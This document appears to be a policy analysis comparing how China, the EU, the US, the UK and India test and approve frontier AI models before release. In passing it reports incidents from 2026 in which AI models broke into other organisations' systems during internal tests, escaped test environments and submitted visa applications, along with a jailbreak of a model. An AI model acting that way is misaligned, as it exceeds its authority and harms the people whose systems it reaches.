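Two reports in November, both relying on unnamed sources, gave different impressions of the law. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* suggested strict control of the most powerful models, while an NDTV report described an approach based largely on existing laws.

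| Question | NDTV Profit | NDTV |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen to powerful models? | The government is weighing a separate set of safety requirements | The government is looking at testing standards to assess safety and reliability |
| Would there be a new law? | Yes, and a draft is in its final stages | Existing laws come first, with new provisions where there are gaps |
| Who would be liable for harm? | Not covered | A liability framework would help decide |
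| Who would test the models? | Not covered | A safety institute, still under consideration, could help build the expertise |
| What stage is the consultation paper at? | MeitY could release it as early as December | Officials are vetting it internally, and other ministries will see it next |

NDTV Profit's headline goes further than its article, which mentions safety requirements but does not say that a model would have to pass a test. Safety requirements could mean anything from a published report to a licence. To make passing a test mandatory, the law would need to set a pass mark and let someone stop the launch of a model that failed.

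The testing standards in the other report might not do this either. A standard fuel consumption test lets buyers compare cars but does not stop an inefficient car from going on sale. A standard for AI models could work the same way, with the liability framework penalising companies that released a model despite poor results.

The two reports therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Both expect a public consultation before formal legislation, and both suggest that the government wants some way to check the safety of models. The government could use existing laws for deepfakes and impersonation, and add new provisions for frontier models. But the reports do not establish whether a company could launch a model after a bad result, or who would decide. According to Hindustan Times, the consultation paper was expected to seek views on the choice of regulator, how to assign responsibility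 for harm, and which safeguards to require.

Indian experts disagree about how much the government can achieve with existing laws. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the rules for intermediaries were useful as a stopgap, but regulation must extend to anyone who uses AI, with specific criminal offences as a deterrent. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the policy think tank The Dialogue, thinks India is right to take its time because sector regulators are already responding to the problems they see. He cites SEBI, which requires investment advisers to tell clients how much they use AI and holds them responsible for their decisions.

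Rizvi's approach works well for investment advice, where mistakes are common enough for a regulator to learn from and usually small enough to put right. It is less convincing for a model that can attack a bank's computers, because the first mistake could be very expensive. Nappinai's proposal would cover more people, but a criminal offence would deter careless developers only if they expected someone to find out what went wrong.

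### When the law could arrive

The government missed its first deadline for the paper, which was 7 November, thirty days after the minister's announcement. On 25 November Krishnan was still promising to release it "shortly", according to Asianet Newsable. If officials still have to send it to other ministries, as the unnamed officials told NDTV, it could take longer than he suggested. Talks between two ministries held up parts of the IT Rules amendments earlier in the year.

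NDTV Profit reports that the public may get 60 days to comment and that the government is considering legislation in the Budget Session of Parliament, which usually runs from late January to early April with a break. If MeitY published the paper on 15 December, comments would close on 13 February. That would leave about seven weeks to read the responses, finish a bill, get cabinet approval and introduce it. The government could manage this if it had already written most of the bill, but then it would have little time to change it in response to comments.

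The requirements would not take effect as soon as the law passed. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and its main duties will not apply until May 2027. If an AI law passed in April 2027 took as long, its main requirements would not apply to developers until January 2031.

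## How do China and the European Union control AI testing and release?

China and the European Union (EU) already have binding rules for AI developers that the officials drafting India's law can study. In China, a company may not open a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has tested it and accepted the company's filing. In the EU, a company can release a general-purpose model without approval, but it must test the most powerful models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict those models and fine their developers.

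### Who has to file in China

China has no comprehensive AI law, although one has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment and a filing from any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

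An earlier draft required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower. In practice, though, the CAC generally applies the requirement to all public-facing products, including ordinary chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise, 2024), an article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers.

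Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore test an unfinished model on its own staff indefinitely, however dangerous the model is. The exemption would cover internal tests like those in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got into other organisations' systems in 2026.

It is less clear whether business customers count as "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide for foreign companies, describes two views. One is that a service used only by the employees of a few named companies is not public. The other is that a standard product sold to any company that wants it can be public even if no consumer uses it.

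A preview for 50,000 people from a waiting list would almost certainly be a public service under either view. The Measures make no exception for beta versions and set no minimum number of users, so the company could not avoid filing by labelling the preview a beta. A trial with 200 invited customers would be harder to classify.

If a company's product calls another developer's model that has already been through the filing procedure, the company only needs to register the product with the local CAC office. A company that trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers, normally needs a full filing. Fine-tuning a filed model can also trigger a new filing, but Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, another guide for companies, says the public rules do not specify how much fine-tuning requires one.

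Article 20 also lets the CAC arrange for technical measures against services from abroad that break Chinese rules, which in practice can mean blocking them. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, foreign companies therefore work through a Chinese subsidiary, often with a Chinese model. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant, for example, uses a ByteDance model, while Siemens filed its own model in December 2025.

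### How a chatbot gets through the review

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. It usually starts with an ordinary algorithm filing, which dates from the rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. The second filing, for the model, takes much more work. The company has to submit:

- a report on its own security assessment
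- the agreement that users will accept
- its rules for the people who label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the questions it used to test the model

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can use the chatbot before the public does. If the officials are unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the CAC had outsourced these tests to other organisations. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only passed documents to the central CAC. The practice may have differed between provinces.

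When the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. The Interim Measures set no deadline for this. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and a registration takes two to three. If this one firm's estimate is right, a company that applies for a full filing in June could still be waiting in December, and by then it may have a better model ready.

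Experts have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts the views of two scholars of Chinese AI policy. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made the process more like licensing. The later evidence favours Sheehan. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) classifies the Chinese system as pre-market approval, and says that registration, the lighter procedure, involves no prior approval of substance.

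The Chinese procedure has some of the same faults as India's permission letter of March 2024. The Interim Measures don't explicitly require the CAC to approve a chatbot, and they contain no criteria for refusal. One of the lawyers said that "practice started first" and formal law might follow. The CAC could still process applications because it had officials to review them, a list of required documents and the means to stop services that didn't comply. MeitY had none of these ready for AI models when it sent its letter.

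After launch, the Measures also require developers to correct a model that produces illegal content and to report the problem to the authorities. The authorities can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service if it refuses to correct the problem or if the case is serious.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The test questions and pass rates come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting a filing number.

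| What the company tests | Material it needs | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90 per cent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5 per cent refused |
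| Training data | Each type of data, such as text or images | 4,000 items checked by people and a tenth of the data checked by software | At least 96 per cent acceptable in the first check and 98 per cent in the second |

The 31 risks are mainly about content. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination. Another twelve are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, or violations of people's rights, such as defamation and loss of privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

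The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon or act against its instructions. A tester could count a request for malware under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require any questions about malware. It tells developers to check their own software for vulnerabilities and backdoors, which helps protect the model from attackers but does not show what an attacker could do with the model.

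A company could pass the second test in the table by making its chatbot refuse every political question, but it would then fail the third, because the questions the chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. The chatbot has to explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to write a leaflet calling for its abolition.

A chatbot can meet the 90 per cent pass mark even if it fails every question about one risk. If a company has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on terrorism. The chatbot could give a dangerous answer to all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent if its other answers were acceptable. An average over 31 risks is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot often produces forbidden content, but a poor test of whether it has one very dangerous ability, because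 a single failure of that kind may matter more than all the acceptable answers.

The company also writes its own questions, so it can choose fairly easy ones. The officials' test accounts provide some protection against this. However, the CAC doesn't publish what its officials ask, and the lawyers interviewed in 2024 expected them to concentrate on content as well. The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* also describes information control as the government's top priority and says developers have lighter duties before release for other risks.

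*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is more optimistic, and argues that the government could extend the system to more severe threats. Administering this would be fairly easy, since officials already get access to models before release and can withhold a filing number. But they would need tests for hacking and other dangerous abilities, and people who could run them, because checking whether an agent can break into a bank takes different skills from checking a chatbot's answers about Chinese history.

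The standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after important updates to a model, so the company makes the initial decision about which updates are important. The company must also keep its filing current and has 10 to 20 working days to update the information, according to Pi and colleagues.

### How many services China has approved

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There had been 748 filings by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). These figures are not counts of models or companies (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026).

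The totals show that Chinese companies have launched many chatbots despite needing prior approval, but not how much the requirement has delayed them or how many products they abandoned. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside it can work out an approval rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it was not really possible to fail, because a company could always adjust its model and try again.

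The pace also raises doubts about how thorough the reviews are. In September and October 2026 the CAC completed 133 filings, more than two a day including weekends. One lawyer said in 2024, when the total was below 200, that the agency was already struggling to keep up and considering a lighter procedure for less risky models. Some local governments also want applications to succeed. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

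Many companies seem to have launched AI products without following the rules. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign whose first targets included services that had not filed or registered. Mondaq reports that the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase. That total includes products with other violations. At the end of April, only about 1,400 services and applications had completed either filing or registration.

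### Releasing a general-purpose model in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes models from the products that companies build with them, which it calls systems. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of tasks and be used in many systems. Developers can release such a model in the EU without prior approval from any authority.

Under the Act, the developer's duties begin when it places the model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. A free beta for 50,000 people in France would therefore normally count as a release, and the company could not postpone its duties by calling the model unfinished. This rule addresses the problem of permanent betas better than anything in MeitY's 2024 letters.

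Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The public cannot learn from any of this whether a model is dangerous. Some open-source models have lighter rules.

The Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this threshold in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable, so a small model with an unusually dangerous skill could still face the stricter duties.

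A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well in advance, the Commission should often hear about a model before training ends. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. It can release the model without waiting for a reply to its notification.

The developer does have to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Act's preamble says the developer should do this particularly before first releasing the model. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

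A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Under the code, companies examine four risks in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. China's list of 31 risks mostly omits these dangers, which are the ones most often raised in the debate about frontier models. The EU's list has no equivalent to China's test of whether a chatbot gives acceptable political answers.

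The EU sets no pass mark for these risks. If a model turns out to be good at attacking power grids, its developer must reduce the risk, but the developer also makes the first judgement about whether it has done enough. It can then release the model, and the Commission has to find out for itself if that judgement was wrong.

### What the Commission has been able to do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

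The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the kind of interface customers use, or access to the source code. After that, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

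A developer that refuses access, supplies misleading information or ignores a required measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum would be 1.2 billion euros for a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, and 15 million euros for a small company with a large model and almost no revenue.

The Commission's AI Office appears to have used its powers quickly. At the end of August, it reportedly sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asking how they tested models for cybersecurity risks and which safeguards prevented models from taking unauthorized actions (Mondaq, 2026). The requests suggest that the AI Office is looking at the right dangers, but all three companies already had models in public use by then.

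A dangerous model can still do harm until the Commission acts, but the threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to suspend a preview voluntarily.

### Article 60 and tests in real-world conditions

The EU requires prior approval for some tests with the public under Article 60 of the AI Act, which covers tests of high-risk systems outside a laboratory and before release. According to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a machine or medical device. It can also be high-risk because it belongs to one of eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 60, as originally adopted, applies to the Annex III systems.

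Suppose a company has developed software that ranks job applicants and wants to try it with three employers in Spain before selling it. It must submit a testing plan to the Spanish market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the EU's AI Act treats the test as approved. But if national law does not allow approval by silence, the company has to wait for a decision.

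This is a compromise between the two rules for unanswered applications. The authority has 30 days to stop a bad test, and an understaffed office cannot delay a good one indefinitely. But a test can begin without anyone having read the plan, and 30 days would be very short for reviewing a general-purpose model.

The company also needs informed consent from the applicants. It must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how they can ask for the software's decision to be reversed or disregarded. Applicants can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and have their personal data deleted. Some law enforcement tests are exempt because seeking consent would make them impossible.

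A test can last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs the time. It has to register most tests in an EU database, have qualified people oversee them, and make sure the software's recommendations can be reversed. If a serious incident occurs, it must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. The authority can inspect the test without warning, require changes, and suspend or end it. The company is liable for any damage it causes during the test.

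### Why a chatbot preview usually falls outside Article 60

If the same company opened a preview of a general chatbot in Spain, it would not normally need the authority's approval, even though the chatbot might have far more users and more dangerous abilities than the recruitment software.

The main reason is that high-risk status depends largely on what a system is for. Software for ranking job applicants is on the Act's high-risk list. A general assistant that drafts emails and answers questions has no listed purpose, and it does not become high-risk merely because a user asks it to compare two CVs. India's medical device rules have the same gap, since they depend on what the manufacturer intends a product to do.

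Different rules apply if someone uses the chatbot for a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapts it to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. Some cases will be hard to classify. The Commission's consultation on classification guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and Mondaq reports that the Commission expects to publish the final version by the end of the year.

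Article 60 is also limited to temporary tests that check whether a system meets the Act's requirements before the company puts it on the market. A preview that gives thousands of people ordinary accounts already supplies the system to the market. Most previews also have a broader purpose, as companies often use them to attract customers as well as to find faults. If the underlying model is above the systemic-risk threshold, its developer has to evaluate it, but no authority has to approve the preview.

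Chatbot users still have some protection. The company must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and it must mark synthetic content. The Commission adopted final guidance on these transparency duties in summer 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). Labels do not protect people from others who misuse the same chatbot, for example to attack their bank.

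### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply (Cooley, 2026).

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
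| Requirements for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The sandboxes are voluntary. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, which supervises the development and testing of its system for a limited time and can include tests in real-world conditions. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it does not face administrative fines under the Act for infringements during the trial, but it remains liable for harm to other people. The authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. At the end, the company gets a report that it can use to help show that it complies with the Act.

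A sandbox could suit an Indian-style preview for a few thousand users, because the authority would see complaints and changes as they happened. But a frontier developer that can already release its chatbot without permission has little reason to apply. The relief from fines is more useful to a startup whose product is clearly high-risk and whose lawyers are unsure what the rules require.

The delay has also weakened the incentive to use Article 60. Until December 2027, the company with the recruitment software can sell it in Spain without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the company has little reason to spend a month seeking approval for a test when it could already sell the product.

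## How do the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea oversee testing, and where does India stand?

The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea, like the EU, let a company open a chatbot to the public without asking permission. To find out what a model can do, the US and UK governments rely mainly on agreements with developers, while South Korea has passed a law. A company can still face a sudden order, as in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models already in public use.

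### Voluntary testing in the United States

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

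By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the public had never seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a criminal could get by bypassing a model's refusals, such as an attack program. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests happen in classified settings.

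The agreements don't let CAISI stop a launch. If it finds that a model can break into hospital networks, it can tell the developer, who decides what to do. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements", but does not say how many of the 40 evaluations led to any.

President Trump added a more formal procedure on 2 June 2026 through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".

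Indian officials are considering a similar capability-based definition. Such a definition can leave developers unable to tell whether their models are covered without asking, as in the United States, where the tests are secret. The American definition is also narrow enough to exclude a model that is very good at designing dangerous viruses but poor at hacking.

The order's wording counts the 30 days back from a model's first release, even if that is a limited preview, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. If a developer wanted twenty banks to try a model from 1 September and the public to get it on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August. Many approval schemes would not cover such a preview.

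The order also bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance". A developer can decline to take part, and can go ahead if the government has not finished its tests after 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order voluntary only "in form", because it creates classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Events ten days later gave companies another reason to doubt how voluntary it was.

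### How the government took two Anthropic models off the market

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

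American users lost access too, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards on Fable 5. It said the jailbreak mostly meant asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without one. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

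If this account is right, the government applied a standard no developer could meet. Anthropic doubts that anyone can currently build a model with no jailbreaks, and said so when it released Fable 5. But officials may have had information they did not share, and a company is poorly placed to judge secret evidence against its own product.

The Commerce Department did not publish the order or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the export control law of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity, if the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. US export rules also treat giving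 controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff in California.

The law doesn't fit this case well. Finding flaws in software is different from building a nuclear or biological weapon, and such letters usually concern particular customers, while this one covered most of the world's population. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

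The June directive probably doesn't legally contradict the executive order issued ten days earlier, though the two appear to conflict. The order's ban on licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. A developer that relied on the promise of no "preclearance" could therefore still lose its product under a different statute.

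The suspension lasted 19 days. The government let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 early, under a separate approval. Commerce then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored both models worldwide on 1 July, with new safeguards and changes to access (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Outsiders can't tell whether the changes the government obtained made the models much safer, because nobody published the problem they were meant to fix.

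The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about motives. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. India's March 2024 permission letter raised similar suspicion because it followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister. A published standard would let people compare how a government treats different companies, though it would not prove that the government was acting fairly.

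Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how officials had used their power.

### What "voluntary" meant after June

OpenAI was the next company to release a major model, GPT-5.6. In its launch post, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It released the model more widely on 9 July. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

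No law required OpenAI to limit the preview, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models, and OpenAI had good reason to think the government could do so again. The arrangement worked rather like prior approval for the wider release, though there was no formal application process or right of appeal.

The White House has kept the details of its framework secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, according to an official, the government finished it by the 1 August deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days later, officials went through what sources called the current draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The White House had no plans to publish it.

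Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them and could give attackers ideas. It is harder to see why the procedure should also be secret, including who decides and how long it takes. A developer that was not at the meeting has to decide whether to join a scheme it has not seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

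### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies on the safety of "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

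The companies' commitments became more specific at a meeting on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

| By | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
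| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These controls would address incidents like those in 2026, when models escaped from test environments. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, sets its own standards, and can launch a model whatever the auditor thinks. The commitments also don't specify what an auditor should do after finding a serious problem.

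A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up the accord. Trump announced it in early October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

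The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force will commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. One of the Force's leaders will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

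The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them. According to Cybernews, the charter covers only how to respond better under existing powers. Those powers include the FTC's authority to act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to be following the accord could face legal trouble even though the accord is voluntary.

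### Bills that would let the US government block a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would replace these arrangements with a law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
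| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, with a power to block unacceptably dangerous models |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to what Indian officials call vetting before rollout. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with evaluators testing models before the company's own staff used them, so it would cover the internal stage at which the 2026 escapes happened. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, by which time developers would probably have released several new generations of models.

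None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won the November elections by a wide margin. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a commentary that favours strong regulation, puts them at 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which looks achievable with a few Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The commentary describes that as much harder, and predicts that Congress will start with more popular measures such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting.

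### What the American states require

The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

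A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including any part that outside evaluators played. It must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Each violation can cost the developer up to a million dollars.

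This makes a company's safety promises enforceable, but the company still writes them, and vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones. California's officials also can't hold back a model after reading a worrying report.

Indian drafters should look closely at how SB 53 treats public testing. Its duties at release apply when a developer "deploys" a model, and the definition excludes giving the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. This sensibly exempts giving a model to a contractor who is paid to look for faults, but a company could also argue that a preview for 50,000 people was mainly an evaluation. That argument would be weak if the preview had subscriptions and advertising, and stronger if it had a free waiting list and a feedback form.

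Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. This is likely, since most leading American developers are based in California and Indian regulators can read reports published there.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The final law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

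The original prohibition would not have required approval either. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. But the prohibition would have made it illegal to release a dangerous model. Under the final version, a company breaks the law only if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, or fails to do what it promised.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual outside audits, from 2028, of whether developers follow their safety procedures. But an annual audit is too slow to serve as a release check. If a company launched a model in February and was audited in December, the public would have used the model for ten months, and the company might already have replaced it.

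California and New York rely on disclosure and penalties, and Illinois adds an outside check. None of these rules requires state approval before a launch.

### How the UK tests models without legal powers

The British government began testing frontier models earlier than most. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, trace its role to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, companies had usually just briefed officials on their models' risks. At the summit they committed to independent testing, and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of it. By June 2024 the institute had tested five models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

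The institute has no regulatory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has not given it a right to demand access to a model. Developers give it access by agreement. For example, Anthropic worked with the institute, the US government and private testers before releasing Fable 5. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards.

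Companies have several reasons to agree. The institute's specialists can find faults that the developer missed, and the institute doesn't charge for this. A developer can also tell customers that a government body has examined its model. Cooperating also makes it easier for ministers to argue that a law is unnecessary.

The arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer can refuse testing if it expects bad results, or it can decide which version to share, how many days the testers get and whether to delay a launch because of what they find. The institute also has to consider how publishing embarrassing findings could affect its next request for access, although its published findings on agents that attacked real targets suggest that it is willing to report bad news.

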